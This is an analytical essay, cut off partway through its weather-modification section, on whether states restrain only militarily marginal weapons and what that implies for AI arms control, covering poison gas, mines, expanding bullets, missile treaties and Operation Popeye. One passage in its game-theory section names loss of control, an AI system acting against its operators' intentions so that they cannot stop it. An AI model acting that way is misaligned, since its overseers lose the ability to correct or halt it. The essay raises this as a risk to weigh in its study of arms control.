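# Why Marginal Weapons Were Banned and Whether AI's Perceived Military Decisiveness Rules Out Restraint

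## The comparison and its terms

Arms control, in which states limit the weapons they develop, build, field or use, is uncommon. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, review attempts at it from antiquity to the present and find that states mostly compete in military technology without any formal or informal agreement restraining them. Some bans have held, however. The 1977 ENMOD convention forbids hostile uses of environmental modification, including weather modification, and a 1995 protocol forbids laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. By most accounts, armies lose little by giving up either weapon.

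Artificial intelligence (AI) looks like the opposite case. Defense establishments describe it as central to future national power. Many people believe states gave up blinding lasers and weather weapons because these were marginal, and so predict that states will not give up AI. A government that accepts this prediction has little reason to try negotiating.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument has four steps, though its users often leave the second unstated.

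1. The weapons that states have successfully banned had little military value.
2. States give up a weapon only when they see little military value in it.
3. Governments and their armed forces believe that AI has very great military value.
4. So states will not restrain AI.

Crootof (2015), a law professor, gave an early version of the argument in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*. Replying to Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, which presented the laser ban as a model for a ban on autonomous weapons, she argued that permanently blinding lasers are not uniquely effective. A "dazzler" that blinds temporarily can often do the same job, whereas an autonomous weapon can work where no human could survive or react in time. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a preprint on coordination failures, extends this reasoning to AI as a whole. It argues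 that restraint was easier with chemical and biological weapons because they were unreliable and hard to control, while AI has "extreme" strategic value in both war and the economy.

Each step can fail independently. Poison gas is the obvious problem for step 1. An enemy who fears gas has to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. Scharre and Lamberth consider this a real advantage, yet most states have kept gas off the battlefield.

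Step 2 generalizes from a small number of successful bans, and the banned weapons had more in common than low military value. Crootof drew on her own historical work and that of Sean Watts, another scholar of weapons law, to list twelve conditions that favor a ban. Only two of them directly concern military value, namely that the weapon is ineffective and that other means exist for the same end. Rejecting step 2 does not make a ban likely, however. Crootof found that only one of the twelve conditions, pressure from civil society, favored a ban on autonomous weapons.

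Step 3 is a claim about what people believe, and AI is such a broad technology that the belief may be reasonable for one use and silly for another.

Another weakness is that the conclusion treats "no ban" as if it meant "no restraint". States never abolished nuclear weapons but did regulate them, and Crootof thought they might treat autonomous weapons the same way. Military AI could also go unrestrained for reasons unrelated to its military value. The Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, lists four obstacles to regulating it under international law: vague definitions, dual use (the same technology serves civilians and armies), strategic rivalry and the difficulty of verification. A fairly unimportant piece of military software might escape all control because nobody can tell whether a rival is running it.

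### Value, and belief about value

Military value means what a weapon adds to a force's ability to win, compared with the other means available to it. A smoke grenade, for example, lets infantry cross a street under fire. An army without smoke would lose more soldiers, wait more often for darkness, or spend more ammunition suppressing enemy fire. Smoke is useful, but nobody expects it to settle a war. A decisive weapon is one that can settle a war or the balance of power largely by itself. Nuclear weapons come closest. States have kept them even though they are plainly more horrible than gas, and Scharre and Lamberth use them to show how much horror military value can outweigh.

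People often use "decisive" more loosely than this. A Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) article opposes a ban on autonomous weapons because states accepting one would forgo technology that "could be decisive in a future conflict", where speed and accuracy count. Speed and accuracy may be large advantages, or they may be advantages like those of smoke grenades, and anyone who uses the argument has to say which.

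Perceived military value is the military value that planners and leaders believe a weapon has or will have. The conclusion depends on this belief, even if it is wrong, because a government deciding whether to sign a treaty cannot know the true value of a weapon that few armies have used and must act on an estimate. For this reason, Scharre and Lamberth describe a state's desire for arms control as a balance between a weapon's *perceived* value and its perceived horribleness.

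The steps tend to mix the two quantities. Evidence for step 1 usually comes from what historians now know about a banned weapon, whereas step 3 is about forecasts. For the argument to work, step 1 has to mean that states banned weapons they believed *at the time* to be of little use. That claim needs different evidence, such as military records and statements from the period rather than a modern engineer's verdict.

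When the argument is framed in terms of belief, the prediction can be right even if AI proves less decisive than expected, because an overrated weapon is as hard to give up as a good one while people overrate it. But the prediction is only as stable as the belief, and estimates of new weapons have been wrong before. Delegates at the 1899 Hague conference restricted weapons dropped from balloons without foreseeing how hard it would be to defend against air attack, and later limits on bombing cities did not survive the Second World War.

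Restraint is a state's choice not to develop, field or use something it could, with or without a treaty. The term covers much more than bans. Germany withdrew its saw-backed bayonet on its own during the First World War, after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers found with one. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped fleets of large warships without abolishing them. Scharre and Lamberth also count cases with no agreement, such as the American and Soviet decisions not to pursue anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs. Anyone who forecasts that AI will escape restraint has to rule out all of these forms.

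### Three things called military AI

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, quoted in Hammerton's *LAWS Need Laws*, uses nearly the same words. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly which target the weapon will strike, or when and where. A drone whose remote pilot chooses the targets is not an autonomous weapon, and some autonomous weapons contain no AI.

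The comparison with lasers fits autonomous weapons best, because both are weapons in the ordinary sense and a treaty can name them. The perceived value of autonomous weapons is high, with military planners regarding them as revolutionary, according to GIGA, a German research institute. But an army can often use a remotely piloted drone instead, so the military value of autonomy itself is whatever the army gains by removing the pilot. That gain may be large against an incoming missile, when no person can react fast enough, but close to nothing against a parked truck.

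A targeting decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for humans to approve. The Israeli army has used two well-known ones, Lavender and The Gospel, in Gaza. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), a Romanian news report, warns against confusing them with autonomous weapons, but adds that the difference can shrink when operators start approving the software's suggestions automatically. Such a system fires nothing and is valuable because it helps people choose targets faster, so it is harder to call decisive. Restraint may still be difficult, because a treaty against weapons that attack without human approval would not cover this software, and from outside it looks like any other data analysis. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) instead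 proposes a category based on AI's role in targeting, advising or decision-making, which could include some decision-support software as well as autonomous weapons.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models are not designed as weapons, but *The LLM Mirage* (2026) applies the laws of war and concludes that a model can become one when someone intentionally develops, modifies or deploys it to produce military effects. Governments value frontier AI for intelligence analysis, cyber operations, logistics and economic growth, among other things. Some people expect very advanced AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to overpower all rivals.

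Step 3 is strongest for frontier AI, where the comparison with lasers is weakest. A blinding laser is one device, while AI is a broad technology. Scharre and Lamberth liken a pledge of "no AI" to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century, which no state could have kept. They add that states did agree then to limit particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets, so the breadth of AI rules out a general ban but leaves narrower ones possible.

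Present models also differ from imagined ones. *The Tragedy of Productivity* scores problems by how hard they are to solve through coordination. AI with general intelligence at or above the human level scores about 3,981, far above anything the preprint directly compares it with in its discussion of AI. The AI competition of 2025 scores about 1,000, level with climate change, on the grounds that several competitors can survive falling behind. The exact figures mean little because they rest on the preprint's own ratings of severity, but even this pessimistic analysis treats the two cases differently.

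### How a weapons treaty comes about

A modern weapons treaty usually begins when a few governments, the Red Cross or a campaign group argue that some weapon is unacceptable. Diplomats and military experts discuss it, often for years. States then agree on a mandate, which sets the scope of the negotiations. Negotiators draft a text, the states adopt it, and each government decides at home whether to ratify it. In general, a treaty binds only the states that join it.

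The forum for many weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in Geneva in October 1980. *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, a list kept by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives 128 parties. The main treaty holds the general rules, and five attached protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. States choose which protocols to join. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law counted 120 ratifications of the protocol on fragments in July 2024, but 110 of the one on lasers and 98 of the one on explosives left behind.

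The parties decide by consensus, so a single determined objector can stop a proposal. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua reports in *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) that in November 2026 more than 100 states favored a new treaty on autonomous weapons, but objections from individual states were enough to block a mandate for one. Much of the support for step 3 comes from this rule, because the government that rates a weapon highest can block a proposal alone, almost regardless of how the average government rates it.

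Natalie Nunn, a lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026) that because the CCW works by consensus, it can limit how far regulation goes. When its members could not agree to prohibit antipersonnel mines, the states that wanted a prohibition wrote the 1997 Ottawa Convention outside it. The drawback is that the states that make or use a weapon may stay out of such a treaty, and Crootof has pointed out that a ban is hard to call successful without them, even if most of the world ratifies it.

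### Four views of the inference

A little game theory helps to place the disagreements. Suppose two rival states can each hold back from a weapon or go ahead with it. Let T be the payoff to a state that goes ahead while its rival holds back, R the payoff to each if both hold back, P the payoff to each if both go ahead, and S the payoff to a state that holds back alone. When T > R > P > S, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma: each state does better by going ahead whatever the other does, and both end up with P although both prefer R. *The Tragedy of Productivity* offers this ratio as one measure of the difficulty:

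τ = (T − R) / (R − P)

The numerator, T − R, is what a state gains by cheating on a rival that holds back, and the denominator, R − P, is what each gains from joint restraint. The preprint treats coordination as feasible when τ is below 1 and as substantially difficult when it is between about 1 and 5. It does not calculate τ for AI because the payoffs are too uncertain. To illustrate with invented numbers, if R = 10 and P = 6, a marginal weapon with T = 11 gives a τ of 0.25, and a weapon that promises a great advantage, with T = 30, gives 5. Even at 0.25, a state gains by cheating in a single round, since T is still larger than R. States keep to the bargain mostly because they fear that a rival will answer in kind, and Scharre and Lamberth consider this fear more important than a treaty's legal status.

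One view is that states give up only weapons they value little, so past bans were all cases like the 0.25, where cheating offered almost nothing. Those who believe AI will decide future wars put T so high that no realistic benefit from joint restraint could match it. Others think planners overestimate AI's military value. They accept that governments behave as if T were 30, but say the true figure is much closer to R. If they are right, experience might lower governments' estimate.

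People who think that knowing the risks can change the calculation argue mainly about the other payoffs. They point to dangers such as loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. If a race is likely to end in disaster for both sides, P might be −10 instead of 6, and τ falls from 5 to 1. If the winner would suffer the same disaster, T falls too, and at T = 15 the ratio returns to 0.25. This works only if leaders believe in the danger, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* concedes that they may not. It also describes how caution could make matters worse. A leader who sees falling behind as a certain and immediate loss, and an AI catastrophe as a distant possibility, may speed up out of fear.

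This last view also faces a problem of timing, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young enough to control, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it, and by the time they know enough, control has become hard. A 2019 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) applies this problem to autonomous weapons. AI may be a partial exception. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) assumes that military systems will probably share the weaknesses of other AI systems. If so, failures in civilian models are evidence about military ones that governments can collect without waiting for a war.

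## The view that states give up only weapons they value little

In a 1928 study of aerial bombardment and the rules of war, Morton Royse held that law restricts a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". In his view, the more efficient a weapon is, the less likely any rule is to limit its use in battle.

Royse described a tendency, which allows exceptions, and AI could be one. The argument against restraining AI depends on the stricter rule that states give up a weapon *only* when they see little military value in it.

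The reasoning behind both versions starts with the risk of cheating. A government that renounces a weapon takes the chance that a rival will keep it. The parties can manage with little trust and few inspections if the weapon is nearly useless, but a single undetected violation could be fatal if the weapon wins wars. A promise made in peacetime also has to hold during a war, when the commanders of a losing army may want back the weapon they gave up. And a useful weapon has supporters inside every government that owns it, who will oppose a ban long before any conference meets.

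### What the main studies say

Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, reviewed the legal history of weapons from poison and the crossbow to nuclear arms. He thought that no existing theory explained why some attempts at regulation succeeded easily while others, aimed at similar technologies, failed. He proposed six criteria, which Scharre and Lamberth summarize as follows:

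- **Effectiveness.** Weapons that give new access to enemy targets and can ensure dominance resist regulation.
- **Novelty.** The record is mixed. States tried to regulate bombing from the air when it was new, but resisted limits on the new submarine.
- **Deployment.** Weapons that armed forces already rely on are hard to restrict.
- **Medical compatibility.** States seldom ban weapons whose wounds military hospitals already know how to treat.
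- **Disruptiveness.** Powerful states try to suppress weapons that could upset the existing order, though they rarely succeed.
- **Notoriety.** Public disgust and organized campaigns make a weapon easier to regulate.

Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, looked for the traits that successful bans share. She counted a ban as successful only if states enacted it and it then limited the weapon's use. Two of her eight factors are whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering and whether it strikes indiscriminately. Two more, effectiveness and the lack of other means, are the tests of usefulness described earlier. The rest are the clarity of the ban, existing law on the weapon, pressure from civil society, and how many and which states join.

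Almost every modern campaign claims that the weapon it opposes causes unnecessary suffering, and governments can disagree about this in good faith. Crootof therefore doubts that the claim improves a ban's chances much unless the injuries also alarm the public.

Scharre and Lamberth reduce the factors that affect arms control to two dimensions, desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how a weapon's perceived military value compares with its perceived horribleness. Feasibility depends on whether states can agree on a clear line, keep to it in practice, and see that others are keeping to it, and on how many states have to cooperate. Arms control is most likely to succeed when both are high.

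The studies put effectiveness at or near the top. Watts discusses it before his other criteria, and Scharre and Lamberth call military value the most important influence on desirability, because states want security above all. They also write that Watts and Crootof agree that effectiveness is arguably the most important factor. This slightly overstates Crootof's claim, since she says she does not discuss the relative weight of her factors. But her conclusion about autonomous weapons relies on usefulness, because she expects states to refuse to give up lawful and "uniquely effective weaponry".

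Effectiveness looks so important partly because it also affects several of the other factors. Armies deploy an effective weapon widely and want exceptions for it in the treaty, which make it less clear what is banned. A ban on a weapon that nobody wants needs little inspection. Someone who scored past bans on feasibility alone would therefore unintentionally measure military value to some extent.

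None of this means that states can never ban a weapon with military value. Scharre and Lamberth reject that claim as an oversimplification.

### Counting the cases

Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts at arms control in a table, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They rate 27 as at least mostly or temporarily successful. The table gives each attempt's outcome and motive but not the weapon's military value, so testing the strict rule requires adding it. The sorting below follows their remarks on value where they make them and otherwise relies on judgments that others could dispute.

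| Military value | Successes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 11 | Poisoned bullets; poison; expanding bullets; weapons causing superfluous injury; saw-backed bayonets; weapons in Antarctica; weapons on the moon; nuclear weapons on the seabed; environmental warfare; fragments invisible to X-rays; blinding lasers |
| Disputed | 3 | Weapons of mass destruction in space; biological weapons; neutron bombs |
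| Substantial | 13 | Firearms in Japan; chemical weapons (1925 and 1993); exports of chemical and biological technology; nuclear tests; nuclear-free zones; the spread of nuclear weapons; numbers of nuclear weapons; missile defenses; intermediate-range missiles; anti-satellite weapons; land mines (1997); cluster munitions |

On this count, about 40 percent of the successes concerned low-value weapons, or just over half if all the disputed cases are counted as low-value. The share also depends on how the agreements are grouped. If the three on chemical weapons count as one case and the four general limits on nuclear arms as another, there are 22 successes, half of which concerned low-value weapons.

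The failures fit Royse's view better. The table has six clear ones: the medieval ban on the crossbow, the 1899 ban on gas shells, the ban on bombing undefended cities, two attempts to restrict submarines, and the 1980 rules on land mines. All six concerned weapons that soldiers found useful. A ban on a weapon that states value little is therefore almost certain to hold, though a ban on one they value highly may not fail.

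Defenders of the strict rule have two good replies. First, the table lists only attempts at restraint. It omits weapons so useful that no government proposes restraining them, and a full list of useful weapons would show far less restraint than 13 successes against six failures suggests. Second, many of the 13 successes were partial. The nuclear powers capped their arsenals, stopped most tests and tried to keep other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, but they kept their own.

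The two most recent bans in the group show how closely states' support for a treaty can depend on a weapon's military value. Scharre and Lamberth think antipersonnel mines are clearly useful, yet by 2022 the Mine Ban Treaty had 164 parties, and states had removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Scharre and Lamberth suspect many governments signed in the calm after the Cold War because they thought they were giving up something they no longer used. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine and Finland suggested they might leave the treaty.

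States defined cluster munitions so that the treaty would ban the crude versions but not the more useful, precise ones, which is roughly what Royse would have predicted. The treaty exempts a munition that contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, seeks a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself. Australia made sure the text would let it keep an artillery shell that scatters two anti-tank submunitions.

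### Poison gas

Chemical weapons are harder to explain away, because most states have kept them out of their wars despite the battlefield value described earlier.

The early history of gas weapons fits the strict rule, since states banned gas when they thought they did not need it and dropped the ban when they found a use for it. In 1899 the Hague conference banned projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating gas. Nobody had yet developed such shells, and the American delegate Alfred Thayer Mahan, a naval officer and historian, objected that no one could prove a weapon inhumane before it existed. Most other governments accepted the ban fairly easily, which the political scientist Richard Price attributed in 1998 to their presumption that gas was not militarily essential. In the First World War Germany released gas from canisters, which the wording did not cover, and the restraint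 collapsed.

States banned the use of gas again in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, after the First World War had shown them what it could do. If states gave up only weapons they valued little, they should have kept it. The protocol had no inspectors and did not ban production or possession, but the armies of the Second World War largely observed it on the battlefield. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also banned production, possession and transfer, and, as the Hoover Institution notes, gave an international organization intrusive powers of verification.

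Fear of retaliation explains part of this. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared before the protocol's ratification that it would no longer bind them if another state broke it. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, above all to murder people in its camps, but never against a power that could retaliate with gas. Bashar al-Assad later gassed Syrians who had no means of retaliating. Scharre and Lamberth base their view of reprisal, mentioned earlier, on cases like these.

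But fear of retaliation applies to most weapons, and it restrained the use of few of them for long. Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities because he expected Britain to retaliate. That restraint ended after German bombers hit central London by mistake and Britain did. The line was clearer with gas because each enemy could tell whether the other had used any at all, whereas with bombing they had to argue about what was a military target and what was an accident.

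Price's work suggests that such a line comes from "grafting", in which campaigners attach a new prohibition to an older one so that some of the old stigma passes to the new weapon. Rules against poison go back to antiquity, and a Strasbourg agreement of 1675 banned poisoned bullets. Gas, unlike shells full of steel, could inherit that stigma. Scharre and Lamberth agree that the process owes much to precedent and is not always logical. They give the example of riot control agents such as tear gas, which police may use against rioting civilians but soldiers may not use against enemy combatants. Neither military value nor fear of reprisal would produce such a rule.

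Fear of retaliation alone also does not easily explain the 1993 convention. If armies avoided gas only because the enemy could answer with gas, a cautious government would have kept some. Instead, states agreed to give up the stocks that were supposed to deter attacks. Inspections can replace part of that deterrent, and large powers have other ways to punish an attacker. Still, the simplest explanation is that by 1993 many governments no longer saw gas as a weapon they might want. Fear of reprisal probably accounts for most of the restraint between equal enemies in wartime, and the taboo for more of it in peacetime and among states with no reprisal to fear.

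Defenders of the strict rule can save it by defining a weapon's value as the advantage that remains after the enemy responds. If both sides use gas, both fight in masks, and the advantage largely cancels out. By that definition, gas had little value to the states that gave it up.

This defense may well be right about gas, but it considerably weakens the argument about AI. Rivals can copy many weapons, and some advantages shrink when they do. To predict that states will never restrain AI, one would have to show both that AI gives an army a large advantage over one without it and that the advantage survives when both armies have it. If it does not, the game described earlier may combine a very high T, the reward for going ahead alone, with a P well below R, so that a race leaves both sides much worse off than joint restraint. States in that position are strongly tempted to cheat but also have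 a strong reason to want an agreement.

### Missiles and neutron bombs

The United States and the Soviet Union were in about this position when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited their defenses against nuclear missiles. A working defense would have been extremely valuable to the side that had it. It would also have threatened the other side's ability to strike back, giving that side a reason to build more missiles or to fire early in a crisis. The two governments limited these defenses partly because the defenses might be effective.

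In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up an entire class of land-launched missiles rather than only limiting them. Nobody thought these missiles were useless, but both countries had other ways of delivering a nuclear warhead, including missiles launched from submarines and aircraft, so each gave up less than the treaty's wording suggests. Crootof treats a weapon's effectiveness as separate from whether it is the only means to its end, and says a weapon is hardest to give up when it is the only means.

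Scharre and Lamberth explain the success of both treaties mainly by feasibility. The rules were complicated, which usually weakens an agreement, but only two parties had to accept them, and they governed what the parties built in peacetime rather than what they did in battle. For the 1972 treaty, each side could monitor the other with its own satellites. Both treaties later collapsed as military power spread to more states. A change in the missiles' value may be one reason, but Scharre and Lamberth stress the number of states involved, and a treaty between two states does not restrain a third. The weapons' value alone does not explain why the treaties worked or why they ended.

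The neutron bomb is weaker evidence. It is a nuclear weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation, with less blast than an ordinary warhead of similar type. American and Soviet restraint on the weapon dates from the 1970s, and Scharre and Lamberth class it as tacit cooperation for strategic stability. But both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so they may have given up little.

### When high value creates support for a ban

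Under Royse's rule, a weapon's military value only makes states less willing to regulate it. That is true for a state that expects to be ahead, but one that expects to fall behind may want a ban because it thinks the weapon will work.

Britain gave up expanding bullets while some in its military still wanted them. In the 1890s British forces found that their new rifle made small wounds that often failed to stop an attacker. A munitions works at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began producing a bullet that expanded on entering the body. At the Hague conference of 1899 the British delegate, John Ardagh, defended it with the racist argument that "savages" kept charging after wounds that would stop a European. Other European governments supported a ban, and British commentators complained, with some truth, that they wanted to take away a useful British weapon. By 1907 Britain had accepted the ban out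 of concern for its reputation.

Something similar had happened with explosive bullets. Inventors first made them to blow up ammunition wagons, and by 1867 they could also explode inside a human body. Russia proposed giving them up if others would, possibly to stop rivals from adopting them widely. Britain hoped that technology would make up for its small army, so it secured a clause that limited the 1868 ban to wars between the signatories. Britain saw value in the bullets and signed because all 19 signatories were European, which left it free to use them in its colonies, where it expected to need them most.

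States' views of air power also depended on their own prospects in it. Britain refused to ratify the 1899 ban on dropping explosives from balloons, but backed its renewal in 1907, when aircraft seemed to threaten British naval supremacy. France, Germany and Italy, which had moved ahead in aeronautics, opposed the renewal. A weapon's military value can also help a ban by making the danger believable. According to a post on the ICRC blog, governments dismissed blinding lasers as science fiction for years, and seriously regulated them only once they looked usable in battle.

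A state that fears falling behind has a motive to seek a ban, but the leading state still has to agree, and Watts found that powerful states rarely manage to suppress a disruptive weapon. Such bans have worked when the leading state had some other reason to accept, as Britain did in 1907, or when two rivals were close enough that neither could count on staying ahead.

### Judging value in hindsight

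The table above rates the value of expanding bullets as "low", as most people today would, but Britain in 1899 would have rated it "substantial". Moving that entry lowers the share of low-value successes from 11 in 27 to 10 in 27, and other entries might move too if someone checked what general staffs wrote about each weapon before its ban.

People tend to underestimate abandoned weapons. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, warns in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people often assume that an abandoned technology was never viable, and that governments would have raced for it if they had seen a chance. A successful ban also removes the evidence that could prove them wrong. Once armies stop developing a weapon, nobody improves its range or accuracy or works out how best to use it, so a century later it looks primitive beside weapons that kept receiving money.

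Maas lists many projects that governments dropped although they looked strategically promising. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust". Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, with about 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. In the early 1990s, the Pentagon's research agency ended a ten-year program to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more applied computing. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them.

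Nuclear programs are the hardest case for the strict rule, because no weapon has a better claim to being decisive. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, many people expected 25 to 30 nuclear powers within a few decades. Scharre and Lamberth count nine in 2022. A defender of the rule can reply that the bomb was worth less to countries that already had a nuclear-armed ally, which is probably true of some that went without it. But if every case of restraint is taken as proof that the state valued the weapon little, no case could disprove the rule, and it can't be used to predict anything about AI.

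Hindsight also distorts the count of cases, because the wars in which a ban failed are famous, while weapons that nobody built usually get little attention. Maas concludes that people underestimate how often restraint has happened, as well as misjudging the reasons for it. He does not claim that all the abandoned projects would have worked. In some of his cases officials did think the technology would fail or cost too much, and in others the cause was a bureaucratic quarrel unrelated to risk or ethics.

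He is also cautious about AI. The projects that governments dropped on their own often would have taken a long time, with uncertain results and nothing profitable to sell along the way. A single institution often controlled the work, or the public disliked it. The Verfassungsblog essay finds these conditions weaker or absent for AI. None of them is a measure of military value, so a technology that earns money at every stage and has many independent developers would be hard to stop even if no military wanted it.

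## Weather modification and the 1977 treaty against it

In 1947 General George Kenney, head of the American long-range bomber force, predicted that the first nation to chart air masses accurately and control where and when rain fell "will dominate the globe". In 1977 governments signed the ENMOD treaty, which people now cite as a ban on a weapon that hardly anyone wanted. Few officials still believed Kenney's prediction by then, and the comparison with AI depends partly on why most had stopped believing it.

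### Early hopes

Excitement about weather modification began at General Electric in 1946, when Vincent Schaefer put dry ice into a freezer to cool it and saw his breath turn into millions of ice crystals. His colleague Bernard Vonnegut soon found that silver iodide smoke also made ice grow in very cold clouds. Their mentor, the Nobel laureate Irving Langmuir, began talking about redirecting hurricanes and turning the arid Southwest into farmland.

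*The pathological history of weather and climate modification* (Fleming, 2006) describes how the company, afraid of lawsuits over side effects, passed the research to the military. If Langmuir was right, a little dry ice or silver iodide could set off a chain reaction in a cloud that released as much energy as an atomic bomb, without the fallout. An attacker could also seed clouds secretly, and the prevailing winds would carry clouds seeded over Europe toward the Soviet Union.

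Howard Orville, President Eisenhower's weather adviser, described some possible military uses of weather control in a popular magazine in 1954. Balloons in the jet stream could release seeding crystals over enemy troops and bog them down in rain, or aircraft could empty clouds of moisture before they reached enemy farmland. Orville thought full control of the weather would take decades of research. Rear Admiral Luis de Florez wanted the government to start work at once, on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

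The evidence that cloud seeding worked was poor from the start, because a cloud that rains after seeding might have rained anyway. In 1951 Langmuir told a meeting that seeding had turned a hurricane toward Georgia. Charles Hosler, a young meteorologist, pointed out that forecasters had already predicted the turn from the surrounding winds. By Hosler's account, Langmuir replied that Hosler was too stupid to deserve an explanation. New York City hired a rainmaker to fill its reservoirs and at first said he had succeeded. After people upstate claimed more than $2 million for floods and other damage, the city commissioned a survey to show that seeding did not work.

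### How to seed a cloud

Seeding needs a cloud containing supercooled water, droplets that stay liquid below the freezing point, so it cannot produce rain from a clear sky. At a secret briefing in March 1974, Lieutenant Colonel Ed Soyster described the method the Air Force used in Southeast Asia. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee later published the briefing in *Weather Modification* (1974).

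The pilot looked for a growing cloud with a strong updraft and dropped cartridges into it about half a mile apart. Each one burned for about 36 seconds while falling some 3,000 feet, and released silver iodide or lead iodide. The particles made the supercooled drops freeze, which released heat, so the updraft grew warmer and rose faster, pulling in more moist air from below. That moisture released more heat as it condensed, and the part of the cloud above the freezing level usually doubled in volume within three to five minutes. Then the top stopped rising, began to evaporate and sank back into the cloud, where its drops grew by colliding with smaller ones and fell as rain.

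The effect normally lasted about half an hour, and six hours at most. Too much seeding, or seeding in the wrong place, tended to disperse the cloud instead.

### Operation Popeye

North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of mostly unpaved roads through Laos. Every summer the monsoon turned these roads to mud. In 1966 the Pentagon's research office proposed using cloud seeding to lengthen the muddy season and cause more landslides and washed-out river crossings. In a trial that October, crews seeded clouds 56 times, and more than 85 percent of the clouds reacted as hoped. The US commander in the Pacific concluded that seeding could be "a valuable tactical weapon".

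Operation Popeye ran during each rainy season from March 20, 1967, to July 5, 1972. Crews flew 2,602 sorties from Thailand and dropped 47,409 seeding cartridges. The program cost about $3.6 million a year and had five aircraft available, which also flew ordinary weather and photographic reconnaissance.

The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that seeding increased rainfall in limited areas by up to 30 percent. It had too few weather stations on the ground to measure the increase, so it calculated the figure from the number of cartridges dropped and the physical properties of the air. In doing so, it partly assumed the effect it was trying to estimate. Comparing seasonal totals across years would not have helped much, since rainfall naturally varied by more than seeding could add.

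Soyster illustrated the results for the senators with figures from June 1971. Crews dropped 1,391 cartridges that month and judged 1,275 of them successful. By the Pentagon's count, rain from seeded clouds affected stretches of road 329 times, but reconnaissance confirmed significant water damage in only 46 of those cases. The number of enemy supply movements detected by remote sensors fell from more than 9,000 a week in early April to fewer than 900 by the end of June, but the monsoon arrives in those months and slows traffic every year. One of June's two sharpest falls in traffic came in the busiest week of seeding and the other during a typhoon.

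Soyster called the results "certainly limited and unverifiable". He said the method suits very few places, because it needs a region where heavy rain already falls and an enemy who depends on primitive roads. Dennis Doolin, the Pentagon official responsible for East Asia, said that if 21 inches of rain were falling anyway and seeding added two, he would not notice the difference from the ground. The Pentagon's own briefing gives little support for the claim in Historic Wings (2013), an aviation history site, that the program was an extraordinary success.

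### Exposure and the Senate campaign

In March 1971 the columnist Jack Anderson reported that the Air Force had been making rain over the Ho Chi Minh Trail since 1967. Claiborne Pell, a Democratic senator from Rhode Island, asked the Pentagon about it. According to Science for the People's *Weather Modification and War*, the Pentagon took three months to tell him the information was classified, so Pell published the whole correspondence. Two months later he and 13 other senators introduced a resolution against environmental warfare.

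The secrecy probably did more damage than the rain. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, told the Senate committee in April 1972 that the United States had never seeded clouds over North Vietnam. In January 1974 he wrote to its chairman that he had just learned of seeding there in 1967 and 1968. Even Doolin, who oversaw policy for the region, had first heard of Popeye from Anderson's column. When Pell finally received his briefing, he compared the program to an elephant that had labored and produced a mouse, and the Pentagon's witnesses more or less agreed. Pell thought people would have minded far less if the program had been public.

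In July 1972 the US government renounced hostile use of climate modification, even if it became feasible, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Environmental Modification Convention*. Climate modification means changing a region's long-term conditions, for instance by melting the Greenland ice cap. The concession was smaller than it sounds, because no one knew how to do this in a controlled way and the promise did not cover seeding clouds over a road.

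Pell kept pressing for a treaty. In July 1973 the Senate voted 82 to 10 for a resolution asking the government to negotiate a ban on environmental warfare and on research for it. The Defense Department's lawyer told Pell in January 1974 that the department did not oppose a treaty but knew too little to judge or draft one, or to say how anyone would verify it. Pell believed the armed services simply wanted to keep their options open.

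### What the weapon was worth by 1974

President Nixon ordered a Department of Defense study that same month. The department found that the state of the art was "minimal" even for fog and rainfall, the best-understood areas. Only two of its weather programs were operational, and both cleared fog. The department still wanted research to continue in case another country achieved a breakthrough.

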